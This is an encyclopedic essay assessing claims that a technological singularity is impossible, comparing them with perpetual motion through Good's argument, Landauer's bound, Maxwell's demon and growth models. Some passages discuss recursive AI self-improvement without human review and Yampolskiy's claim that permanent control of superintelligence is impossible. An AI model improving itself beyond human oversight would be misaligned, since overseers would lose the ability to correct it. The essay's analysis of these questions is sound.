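# Arguments that a technological singularity is impossible, and the comparison with perpetual motion

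## What is being called impossible

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history. It would come when machines can design better machines than people can, and those machines design better ones still, until they far surpass human ability. Some writers expect this within decades. Others hold that it can never happen, and a few of them compare it to perpetual motion, the old idea of a machine that runs for ever without fuel. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith compare their thesis that human-level AI is impossible to the thesis that nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine.

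Whether a technological singularity is impossible depends on what the term means. By "the singularity", people may mean anything from the consequences of a very clever computer to a quantity that grows to infinity, and a proof that nothing can grow to infinity may be irrelevant to whether such a computer is possible or what would follow from it.

### Good's argument

The argument under attack comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who began with a definition: an ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. The philosopher David Chalmers afterwards spelled out some steps that Good had left to the reader.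 With the additions of Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine will therefore design machines better than any person can.
4. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning holds for that machine, and for each one after it.
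6. Each machine does what it is able to do.
7. A series of ever better machines follows, which Good called an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence falls far behind.

Lines 1, 2 and 6 are premises, and the rest should follow from them and the definition. Chalmers needs line 6 because ability alone produces nothing. A war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop the series without making it impossible.

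The argument depends mostly on the step from line 4 to line 5. The first machine designed the second, which is a better designer, so the second can design a third that is better still. This works only if more intelligence always yields a better design, however far the series goes. Good also gave no reason for the steps to stay large. The gains could shrink with each generation, so that even an endless series of improvements added up to too little to be called an "explosion".

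Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". Vinge first used it in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to Vinge's own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and explained it more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. There Vinge credited an earlier use to the mathematician John von Neumann, but thought that von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Its arrival would be "a point where our models must be discarded", so nobody living before it could forecast what would follow. Vinge thought this intelligence might emerge in a single computer, a large network, people closely joined to computers, or people whose brains biologists had improved.

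The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public in 2005 with the book *The Singularity Is Near*, which emphasized the acceleration of technology as a whole. Chalmers reports that Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, a skeptic, reports in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, and Vinge would have been surprised to see superhuman intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. Good's date has passed without such a machine, which counts against Good as a forecaster but does not affect the seven lines of argument.

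Writers use the following terms loosely, so this section defines them. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI that matches human ability across most intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of it; Chalmers requires it to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until machine ability far exceeds human ability. The *technological singularity* is the break in human history that people expect such an explosion to cause.

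Some authors, Chalmers among them, use "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself. Mathematicians use it for a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. Walsh's example is 1/(1−t), which has a *finite-time singularity* because it has no finite value when t reaches 1. Exponential growth, such as 2^t, stays finite at every date. Walsh notes that many who believe in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, so they do not believe in a singularity in the mathematical sense.

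### Five claims

Good's argument and its later versions contain at least five separate claims. In rising order of strength they are:

1. Machines can reach human-level intelligence.
2. Machines can help build better successors.
3. The process can continue without people.
4. The process accelerates.
5. Machine ability reaches infinity in a finite time.

The claims are listed in order of ambition, but they do not form a strict logical chain. A machine well short of human level at most things might still program well enough to help build its successor, so the second claim could be true even if the first is false. Progress could also accelerate while people stayed in charge of every step. An argument against human-level AI therefore needs a further premise to refute the other claims.

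Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine set on building a more intelligent machine would at first need human help, that it would have to persuade people to give it, and that only an AGI could do so. The premise about persuasion looks weaker now than it did when they wrote. Engineers at AI companies don't need to be persuaded to work on the next model, and AI already does some of the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites a figure showing that AI writes most of the new code at one such company, Anthropic.

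Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and sorted them by who checks each improvement, which gives "without people" a more exact meaning. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic test checks the changes while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a third kind, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the published work is of the second kind, and in nearly all of it the system improves against a fixed outside standard. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended" for the rarer case in which the system may also rewrite the standard. A system without human review can still have outside checks, since a proof checker or a laboratory experiment can catch an error with nobody watching.

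The claim that intelligence will accelerate distinguishes an intelligence explosion from steady progress, and it is the hardest to state precisely. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so "it is accelerating" has no definite meaning until someone says how to measure intelligence. Chalmers and Walsh both assume a workable measure for the sake of argument.

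The idea of infinite growth comes from adding up ever-shorter intervals. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that machines take over the design work. Once the designers run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within four years. Chalmers, who traces this reasoning to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, concedes that the laws of physics forbid this result. But he also thinks it unlikely that human brains are near the physical limit, and if they are not, machines could stop well short of infinity and still far surpass us.

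Refuting a prediction of infinite growth does not rule out large growth, as the history of world population shows. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted nearly 2,000 years of population estimates to an equation that runs to infinity around late 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) recounts that they named Friday 13 November as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. A finite planet cannot hold infinitely many people, so the infinity could be refuted without waiting for the date. But it would have been badly wrong to conclude in 1960 that the population would not grow much, since it rose from about 3 billion that year to more than 8 billion by the predicted day.

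Population growth also stopped accelerating, but because people chose to have fewer children. The equation gave fairly accurate figures through the 1980s and began to fail only around 1993. No one could have predicted the fall in births, or its timing, from the impossibility of an infinite population. The population is still growing, and the United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Similarly, a proof that no machine can reach infinite ability leaves open whether machines will match people, build better successors, do so unaided, or improve at an accelerating rate along the way. A critic who thinks the acceleration will fail has to identify what would end it, as falling birth rates did for population.

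### Three senses of "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between senses of "impossible". Something is *technically* impossible if present technology cannot do it. Their example is controlled nuclear fusion that gives out more energy than it takes in. Future technology may make such things possible, so technical impossibility does not show that something will never happen.

A thing is *physically* impossible if it would break the laws of physics. For this kind of impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith cite the scallop theorem, a result about swimming in very thick fluids. A scallop moves by opening and shutting its shell. In a thick enough fluid, shutting the shell undoes the movement produced by opening it, so the animal ends up where it began. Landgrebe and Smith state the theorem for swimming objects of every type, but it covers only strokes that look the same when run backwards. At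 the size of bacteria, water behaves like syrup, yet many bacteria swim by turning a corkscrew-shaped tail. This is a small error in a long book, but it shows that any argument from physical law must establish that the machine in question meets the law's conditions.

*Mathematical* impossibility means that a precisely stated problem has no solution, whatever the data, the hardware or the skill of the people working on it. One of Landgrebe and Smith's examples is the halting problem. No single program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Another is the n-body problem, which asks how several bodies move under one another's gravity. Landgrebe and Smith mean that no exact general formula can be found for it. A problem that provably has no exact solution can still have a useful approximate one. Engineers steer spacecraft past several planets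 by computing the path in small steps, to the accuracy that the mission needs.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because no mathematical model can predict a system as complex as the human brain. They contrast this claim with those of most other critics, who in their reading say only that the singularity might not happen.

Walsh calls a technological singularity "improbable", but in the same article he predicts that AI will pass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He says that the reasons for doubt do not make the singularity physically impossible, but put the burden of proof on those who predict such fast growth in machine intelligence.

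The evidence that could change a critic's mind depends on what the critic claims. Walsh and Thorstad make claims about how fast AI is likely to improve, which new measurements of AI progress can strengthen or weaken each year. No measurement could overturn a sound proof of impossibility. But a proof with one false premise establishes nothing, and a machine that does what the proof forbids is enough to show that a premise was false.

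### Which claim each argument attacks

The arguments against a singularity fall into six groups. Only one group, based on the complexity of the brain, would rule out human-level AI entirely. The arguments based on energy, surroundings and diminishing returns apply mainly to runaway growth. A person could accept all three and still expect machines more intelligent than any human, as Walsh does.

| Argument from | What its proponents hold | Claim under attack |
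|---|---|---|
| Energy | Computing takes power and gives off heat, so growth has a ceiling | Infinity in finite time (5); acceleration (4) as well, if the ceiling is close |
| Information | A system that learns only from its own output learns nothing new | Continuing without people (3), where nothing else corrects the machine |
| Complexity of the brain | No mathematical model can reproduce human intelligence | Human-level intelligence (1) |
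| Self-reference | No machine can design, or reliably check, a machine better than itself | Better successors (2), above all without people (3) |
| Surroundings | Intelligence depends on a body, a society and tools as well as a brain | Acceleration (4); also continuing without people (3), for a machine cut off from the world |
| Diminishing returns | Each improvement is harder to find than the last | Acceleration (4) |

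## The comparison with perpetual motion

A critic who compares the singularity to perpetual motion is claiming that it is impossible, not just unlikely. Physicists reject a perpetual-motion machine without studying the drawings because they know it must fail, even if they don't yet know which part will fail. If self-improving AI were impossible in the same way, people could dismiss AI companies' hopes without looking at how those companies work.

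### Rejecting a machine unseen

A perpetual-motion machine of the first kind would do work forever without taking in energy. Many designs are wheels, including one that goes back to the twelfth-century Indian mathematician Bhaskara, in which weights swing outwards on one side and inwards on the other. The weights further from the axle have more leverage, which is supposed to keep the wheel turning, but there are fewer of them at any moment, so the two sides balance. In a seventeenth-century design, a magnet is meant to draw an iron ball up a ramp to a hole, where the ball drops back to the start. This fails because a magnet strong enough to pull the ball up the ramp would also stop it from dropping through the hole.

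Each of these machines fails for its own reason, and an inventor who learns the reason can alter the design and try again. The law of conservation of energy rules them all out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that an intelligence explosion could happen, explains why in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. Every interaction between particles leaves their total energy unchanged, so a machine made of interacting particles cannot gain energy, however many gears it has. An inventor who claims a gain has to identify a part that breaks the laws of physics, because the whole machine cannot break them if none of its parts do.

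A machine *of the second kind* would take heat from its surroundings and turn all of it into work. A ship, for example, might drive its propeller with heat drawn from the sea, leaving a trail of ice. Such a machine would conserve energy but violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the *entropy* of an isolated system never falls. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many states the particles could be in, given what an observer knows about them.

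Yudkowsky explains this law by counting states. Suppose some water could be in any of four states, and a machine beside it is in one known state. The laws of motion never take two different starting states to the same end state, so four possibilities at the start remain four at the end. The machine can force the water into a single state only if the machine itself could then be in any of four. A refrigerator works this way, cooling its contents and warming the kitchen. An engine of the second kind would have to cool the water without such a change elsewhere, turning four possibilities into one. Warm water might still turn into ice and electricity by chance, but the odds are too small to matter.

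Scientists stopped examining perpetual-motion machines before they had these laws. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris refused to consider any more of them, or any more attempts to square the circle (to construct a square equal in area to a given circle with only a ruler and compasses). Jacob (2005) asks in the subtitle of *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy* whether the ban was an authoritarian decision. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, and Ferdinand von Lindemann did not prove that squaring the circle is impossible until 1882. In 1775 the Academy had only a long record of failures and the mechanics of the time to go on. That was good evidence but not conclusive, since people had also failed to fly for centuries before two men crossed Paris in a balloon in 1783.

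The laws of thermodynamics let physicists be sure that a perpetual motion machine would fail before they could explain why. In 1900 Gabriel Lippmann described a tiny wheel with a ratchet that lets it turn only one way. Gas molecules strike the wheel at random, so it ought to creep forward and could lift a weight, using only the heat of the gas. For twelve years nobody could explain exactly why this would fail, but physicists still did not believe it would work. Then Marian Smoluchowski showed that heat also shakes the catch of the ratchet, so the wheel sometimes slips backwards. The United States patent office is just as confident, and asks for a working model of a perpetual motion machine, which it does not ordinarily do for other inventions.

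When a machine seems to run without any energy supply, physicists look for a hidden one. Charles Redheffer charged the public high prices to see a perpetual-motion machine in Philadelphia, and later set one up in New York. There an engineer noticed that it ran unevenly and found a man turning a crank on the floor above. Cox's timepiece, an eighteenth-century clock, was not a fraud, but it also had a source of energy that was hard to see. It was wound by changes in air pressure, so it didn't need winding by hand.

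The proof against perpetual motion therefore needs three things:

1. A quantity that cannot increase inside a boundary unless more of it comes in from outside.
2. A boundary that none of it crosses.
3. A machine that works only if the quantity increases inside the boundary.

The proof rules out every design of the machine, but only if all three conditions hold. Cox's clock works because energy crosses the boundary. A planet circles its star for billions of years without fuel, but it drives nothing, so it does not need a gain in energy.

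Intelligence is a poor candidate for the conserved quantity. A teacher does not become less intelligent when her pupil surpasses her, and a company can copy a program without losing the original. Turning the comparison into a proof requires naming some other quantity and showing that the machine needs more of it and cannot get it.

### Who makes the comparison

Landgrebe and Smith argue against AGI on the grounds that nobody can model the brain mathematically. They use the comparison to answer the objection that new mathematical methods might capture complex systems. Someone might equally hope, they reply, for a new physics that permits perpetual motion. They say the new mathematics would have to be a greater discovery than the calculus. They add that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance would ever be possible, and that nobody today has even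 a proposal for one. In *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), a University at Buffalo press release, Smith says that he and Landgrebe do not expect one.

Used in this way, the comparison is about how certain the conclusion is. Landgrebe and Smith name no quantity that would have to increase and no boundary around the machine. If anything, a boundary would weaken the comparison, because perpetual motion is impossible for a machine cut off from its surroundings, whereas the brain is hard to model partly because it is not cut off. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out that an exact simulation would need the starting state of about 10^26 particles, together with the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. That paper restates their thesis without weakening it but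 does not use the comparison with perpetual motion.

The impossibility of perpetual motion is more certain than the impossibility of a singularity. A working perpetual-motion machine would show that a thoroughly tested law is false, whereas a new and better method of modelling complex systems would not contradict any accepted theorem. Landgrebe and Smith give a mathematical argument that present methods cannot model such systems, and that argument has to be judged on its premises. For the claim that no future method will succeed, they rely in the foreword on the judgement of great physicists and the lack of current proposals. Those grounds are closer to what the Academy had against perpetual motion in 1775 than to what physicists had after the 1840s. The calculus is also an awkward standard to choose, since people did discover it.

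AI researchers also failed repeatedly. For decades they built learning programs that were supposed to improve themselves, but the programs kept stalling at a low level. Some researchers concluded that an endlessly self-improving machine was impossible, and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". They had good evidence about the programs they had tried, but to establish a general law they would have needed a reason that also applied to programs nobody had written yet.

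Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, compares perpetual motion to the singularity rather than to human-level AI. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence (2025) imagines the car makers of 1925 investing heavily in a race to build a car that needs no fuel. He wonders whether the billions that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is spending on superintelligence are the modern equivalent. He adds in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the equivalent of perpetual motion is investing in a "superintelligence singularity". He has no doubt that AI itself will transform the world as much as the car did.

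Lawrence published the comparison before he had a proof to support it. In the same post, he announces a paper on the links between information and thermodynamics. He calls the work "still a long way from its destination" and expects readers to find misunderstandings and clumsy mathematical errors in the paper.

In a March 2026 talk, *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, Lawrence asked on an early slide whether superintelligence is impossible, like perpetual motion, and answered yes on later ones. He argued on those slides that superintelligence violates four limits: nothing can learn infinitely fast, memory is finite, erasing information requires energy, and no process is perfectly efficient. He asked the question again in October, in *Information and Intelligence* (2026), but left it open in the slides.

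The more cautious version is better, because the four limits apply just as well to an ordinary car. No car has infinite speed or unlimited fuel, and every engine burns fuel and wastes some of it. Yet engineers have built faster and more efficient cars for a century without violating any of these limits. The limits rule out a superintelligence that learns at infinite speed or runs without energy. To show that they also rule out a more modest one, someone would have to calculate that they take effect at or below its level of ability.

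One other line in the March talk, "can't create information", is closer to the logic of perpetual motion. Here Lawrence does have a quantity, and his theory also has a boundary. It describes an imaginary system, the "inaccessible game", and nobody outside can extract information from it or add any. He assumes that a certain total of information inside it stays constant, and he told his October audience that if this assumption is flawed, everything else he has done collapses. Even a sound theory of isolated systems would apply to AI only if AI development took place in isolation, and the talks offer no argument that it does.

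*What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports that people have likened recursive self-improvement to perpetual motion. It notes that thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion, and asks whether any similar proof rules out recursive self-improvement. The post looks at mathematics, the theory of computing and physics, and finds many limits, such as the amount of computation possible in a given volume and the need to manufacture chips, but no such proof. The author once expected a superintelligence to become infinitely intelligent within a second, but came to expect a laborious process that outpaces human research and may eventually level off. One commenter objected even to this forecast, arguing that a limit on how far a machine can improve does not show how long it will take to get there.

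People who fear superintelligence also use the comparison. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in a podcast interview that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the argument in premises. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, while the AI keeps modifying itself. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and checking a program mathematically never gives complete certainty.

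The closest thing to a fixed quantity in Yampolskiy's argument is the probability that a disaster has happened by a given date. This probability can never fall over time, but it does not have to approach 100%. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved each year after, the total probability would always stay below 2%. His premises count against a perfect guarantee of safety, but an imperfect safeguard might still last as long as anyone needs it.

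### Power, chips, data and experiments

The main reply to the comparison is that companies keep supplying AI development with electricity, new chips and data, experimental results and the work of their staff. Even a skeptic can accept this. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) predicts that major new ideas in AI will remain the work of humans for the foreseeable future. But it describes the goal as a system that sustains its own improvement without continuing human intervention, while drawing on computing resources, power and data. Such a system would no longer need people to do the research, but they or their machines would still have to supply the power.

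The word "self-improvement" encourages the mistake because it suggests one program working alone on its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as a process that can involve AI agents, people, automatic tests and computing infrastructure together. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds that improvements travel between laboratories through published research, shared software and people who change jobs. Here, a *closed* system is one that receives no energy or information from outside, and an *open* system is one that does. Current AI development is open, like Cox's clock.

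A critic can respond by drawing the boundary around the whole Earth, so that it includes the power stations and chip factories. Sunlight still comes in, but the supply is finite, so growth must stop at some point. To show that it must stop before machines far surpass people, however, the critic would have to estimate how capable machines could become with the available energy and materials.

A stronger response is that a system can be open to one thing and closed to another. A petrol engine in a sealed room runs out of air and stops with fuel still in the tank. A machine with unlimited electricity might likewise run out of information, and Yudkowsky gives an example of this in which all three conditions do hold.

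His example depends on Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a tiny door between two boxes of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, until one box is hot and the other cold. A heat engine could then run on the temperature difference. The demon does not break the second law, because it must observe the molecules, and gaining information about them increases entropy elsewhere. But if it could know their speeds without observing them, it would be a perpetual-motion machine of the second kind. Yudkowsky concludes that nothing can form accurate beliefs about a thing without interacting with it.

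The quantity here is information about the outside world, and the boundary is the lack of observation. The impossible machine would discover such facts by thought alone. An AI in a room with no sensors and no connection could not work out today's weather in Lima, however intelligent it was. Yudkowsky makes an exception for logical truths, which a computer can in principle work out using almost no energy. The AI might therefore still prove theorems or find a faster algorithm, and a faster algorithm is one way to build a better AI.

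Comparing that machine to perpetual motion is fair, but few people are trying to build it. A model that trains on its own output with nothing to correct it matters more in practice, and is the main target of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). An AI that runs experiments, or checks its programs by running them, is a different case because the results can correct it.

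### Chain reactions, compound interest and evolution

People who take an intelligence explosion seriously also make comparisons, but they have less to prove, because one working example refutes a claim that something is impossible, while no number of resemblances can establish it. A nuclear explosion refutes the claim that no process can feed on its own products, but it does not show that AI research is such a process.

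In a nuclear chain reaction, a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one other on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. This growth doesn't violate conservation of energy, because the energy was in the nuclei from the start. John von Neumann thought that machines that build machines would have a similar threshold, a critical size above which each could build something more complex than itself.

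Burtsev turns this idea into a formula. His "recursive reproduction number" plays the part of the number of new splits per split:

reproduction number = gain ÷ hardening

The *gain* is how much a small improvement in an AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, counting only the part that survives testing and reaches the next system. The *hardening* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next above 1 and fade below it.

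In one version of the model, ability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of present methods, and the hardening at ability *x* is 2/(1−*x*). If the gain stayed at 6, for example, the reproduction number would start at 3, drop to 1 when ability reached two thirds, and keep falling. An explosion would begin and then die out, although Burtsev notes that a scientific breakthrough could move the limit and allow more growth.

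Unlike perpetual motion, a chain reaction does not require a gain that physics forbids, but whether one occurs has to be measured. A solid lump of natural uranium will not explode, however large it is, because too few of its neutrons cause further splits. Burtsev writes that tests of AI's research ability do not yet show how much an improvement in that ability speeds up later AI development. Rapid progress does not settle whether a chain reaction is occurring, because in his basic model extra money and chips speed up research without changing the reproduction number.

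Compound interest is a more modest comparison. Interest earns interest, so the balance grows exponentially. Borrowers pay that interest out of what they earn elsewhere, so an account is an open system too. The growth also has limits. A penny at 5% a year would be worth about 10^40 pounds after 2,000 years, but no account has come near that, because banks fail and heirs spend the money.

Compound interest also grows too slowly to produce the explosion, because the interest rate stays the same. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the difference in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Suppose an AI's ability, *A*, grows at the rate *kA^r*, where *k* and *r* are constants. When *r* is 1, doubling the ability doubles the speed of improvement, as with compound interest. When *r* is greater than 1, doubling the ability more than doubles the speed, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite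 time. If *r* is 2, and *k* and the starting ability are both 1, the ability at time *t* is 1/(1−*t*), which is Walsh's example of a finite-time singularity.

Ord also describes growth between the two, in which *A* grows at the rate *A* × log *A*. It eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real AI to follow the equations to infinity. He thinks such growth would probably be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. If it flattened only after ability had risen many thousandfold, the equation would still have described the part people care about most.

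The LessWrong post's main evidence is a comparison with evolution. A blind process turned apes into humans, so intelligence can increase without intelligence guiding it, and a process that aims to increase it ought to be more efficient. The post calls this "a kind of weak existence argument".

Opponents of evolution have long argued that it violates the second law because it produces order. They mistakenly treat the Earth as a closed system. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) explains, in an account of the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's work, that living things are open systems. They keep their own order by exporting entropy to their surroundings, and nearly all life depends on energy from the Sun. Natural selection also constantly receives information, because the environment determines which variants survive.

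Evolution therefore refutes any general rule that a less intelligent process cannot produce a more intelligent result, but it offers much less support for an intelligence explosion. Modern humans took several million years to evolve from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, and no animal deliberately redesigned its own offspring along the way. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* similarly objects that Vinge's prediction concerns a system that keeps increasing its own capacity for self-improvement and has "no known counterpart in the physical world". The lack of a precedent is a reason for doubt but not a law of nature, since steam engines also had no natural counterpart when engineers first built them.

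## What thermodynamics allows

Computers and brains both give off heat. If thinking always released some minimum amount of heat, a machine with a limited power supply could do only a limited amount of thinking. This is the most literal version of the comparison with perpetual motion. Anyone can test it with numbers, because physicists know the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, a basic step in computing.

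### Maxwell's demon

In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones by opening and closing a door. The door can be so light that moving it takes almost no work, so the demon seems to lower the entropy of the gas just by knowing which molecules are approaching.

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a box containing a single molecule. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, analyses this engine in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011). One cycle runs as follows:

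1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule on one side.
2. It observes which side the molecule is on and records "left" or "right" in its memory.
3. It attaches pulleys so that the molecule, as it pushes the partition towards the empty side, lifts a weight.
4. The molecule takes in heat from the surroundings as it pushes, and so keeps its speed.
5. The demon removes the pulleys and the partition.

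The weight has risen, the box has returned to its original state, and the energy that lifted the weight came from the heat of the surroundings. If nothing else had changed, this would be a perpetual-motion machine of the second kind.

Several physicists looked for an overlooked use of energy in step 2. The demon needs light to see the molecule, and Dennis Gabor and Léon Brillouin thought that the light's energy offset the work gained. Bennett rejects this explanation because he and others have designed mechanisms that could record the molecule's position with no minimum energy use. He points instead to the memory, which was blank at the start and now holds "left" or "right", so the machine as a whole has not returned to its starting state. The demon has to blank the memory before using it again. Rolf Landauer, also of IBM, had argued in 1961 that erasing a bit releases heat, and this heat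 is at least as great as the work the engine gained.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton tried to get round this with a demon that seems to erase nothing. It follows one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. The right-hand routine ends by changing a memory from "right" to "left", which a machine can do without dissipating energy because the memory is already known to hold "right". Bennett replies that both routines lead back to the same first instruction, leaving the demon with no record of which one it has just finished. Two possible histories have merged into one, which amounts to erasure.

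Earman and Norton also object more generally that if the demon obeys the second law, Landauer's principle is not needed to show that it fails, and if the demon does not obey the law, no principle about information will stop it. Bennett partly accepts this, and defends the principle mainly as a way of showing which step must give off heat. Landauer's principle is therefore the second law applied to memory, and adds no further obstacle to thinking machines.

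### The cost of erasing a bit

Landauer's bound is a short formula:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

- *Q* is the heat released for each bit erased, in joules.
- *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, which converts temperature into energy.
- *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, about 300 in a warm room.
- *ln 2* is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. It appears because a bit has two possible values.

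Erasing a bit normally releases heat because of the second law of thermodynamics, which also explains why refrigerators give off heat. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the bit goes from two possible states to one. The total number of possible states of the bit and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain possible states, normally by absorbing heat.

At 300 kelvins, Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase one bit is about 2.9×10^-21 joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at that bound would be enough to erase 7×10^21 bits a second. One gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would be enough to erase 3.5×10^29 bits a second.

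Nobody knows how many bit erasures human thought requires. In the March talk that likened superintelligence to perpetual motion, Lawrence put the brain's computing at between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. If each operation erases one bit, a year at the lower rate requires at least about 100 joules. The brain uses about 6×10^8 joules a year, which would be about seven million times the thermodynamic minimum at the lower rate, or seven thousand times at the higher one. Lawrence offered these figures as evidence that intelligence has physical limits, but they also show how far away the limits are. Even at the higher rate, a gigawatt used at the thermodynamic minimum would power the operations of 350 billion brains, more than forty times the number of people alive.

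Today's computers are far from the bound either way one measures them. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) report in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, used 21 megawatts to perform 1.685×10^18 operations a second. That is about 1.2×10^-11 joules per operation, which at the bound could erase more than four billion bits. An operation that combines two 64-bit numbers and discards both needs to erase at most 128 bits. By that count, Frontier used about 34 million times the minimum energy. Chips have improved since 2023, but a computer a hundred times as efficient as Frontier would still use more than 300,000 times the minimum.

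### Computing without erasing

The bound applies only to steps that lose information. Adding *x* to *y* loses none if the computer keeps *x*, because subtracting *x* restores the old *y*. Such a step is *reversible*, and there is no minimum amount of energy it must release as heat. In 1973 Bennett showed that a programmer can rewrite any computation as reversible steps if the computer keeps a copy of its input. The rewritten program need not take much more time or memory.

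Physicists have described machines that would run such programs. One design computes with colliding billiard balls and uses up no energy if nothing disturbs them. Others let random molecular motion carry the computation forward, and the energy they use per step approaches zero as they run more slowly. Bennett points out that cells copy DNA into RNA by chemical reactions that are close to reversible in practice.

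Stiefel and Coggan doubt that a reversible computer could ever reach the speeds that AI needs. They may be right, but their doubt is about engineering. Landauer's bound limits how much computing a watt can power unless engineers learn to build practical reversible computers.

### Lawrence's inaccessible game

Lawrence hopes to find a deeper connection between information and energy. Lawrence (2025), in *The Inaccessible Game*, describes an imaginary system of variables that changes by itself, with no players, according to four axioms:

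1. When a process has two stages, the information lost is the sum of the losses at each stage.
2. When a coin toss decides between two processes, the loss is the average of their losses, weighted by the odds.
3. A slight change to a process changes the loss only slightly.
4. The system is isolated, so that nobody outside can learn anything about it.

John Baez, Tobias Fritz and Tom Leinster proved in 2011 that, under the first three axioms, lost information can only be measured as the fall in entropy multiplied by a constant. The fourth axiom is Lawrence's own. He also requires that every variable count in the same way and that the total grow in proportion to the number of variables. He concludes that the entropies of the separate variables always add up to the same total, *C*.

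Isolation alone does not guarantee a constant total. Suppose a sealed box contains one coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails (an entropy of one bit) and another that certainly shows heads (an entropy of zero). If a mechanism in the box turns the second coin to match the first, each has an entropy of one bit, and the total has doubled without anything crossing the boundary. Lawrence's two extra requirements determine what form a conservation law would take but do not show that one exists, so the constant total is best read as an assumption.

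This gives the relation I + H = C, where *H* is the joint entropy of all the variables, *I*, the "multi-information", measures how strongly they are correlated, and *C* is the fixed sum of their individual entropies. Two fair coins tossed separately have an *H* of two bits and an *I* of zero. If the coins always match, each is still uncertain by one bit, so *C* is still two, but seeing one coin reveals the other, so *H* and *I* are each one bit. Lawrence also assumes that *H* rises as fast as the fixed total allows, so the correlations fade. In his October talk, he compared this to a ball rolling downhill, with correlation as the potential energy and entropy as the kinetic energy.

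Lawrence derives Landauer's bound from the game in three steps. First, erasing a bit lowers the entropy of one variable, so the entropies of the others must rise by the same amount. Second, if the system merely moved the information to those variables, it could move it back, so true erasure must also raise *H* and destroy correlations. Third, in very large systems that meet certain conditions, the fixed total behaves like energy, and the lost bit then corresponds to at least kT ln 2 of heat. This last step is loose because the formula links energy to the total entropy, which the game holds fixed, but Lawrence puts in the change for the erased variable alone. Even if he can repair this, the result will be a new derivation of a known bound, no stricter than before.

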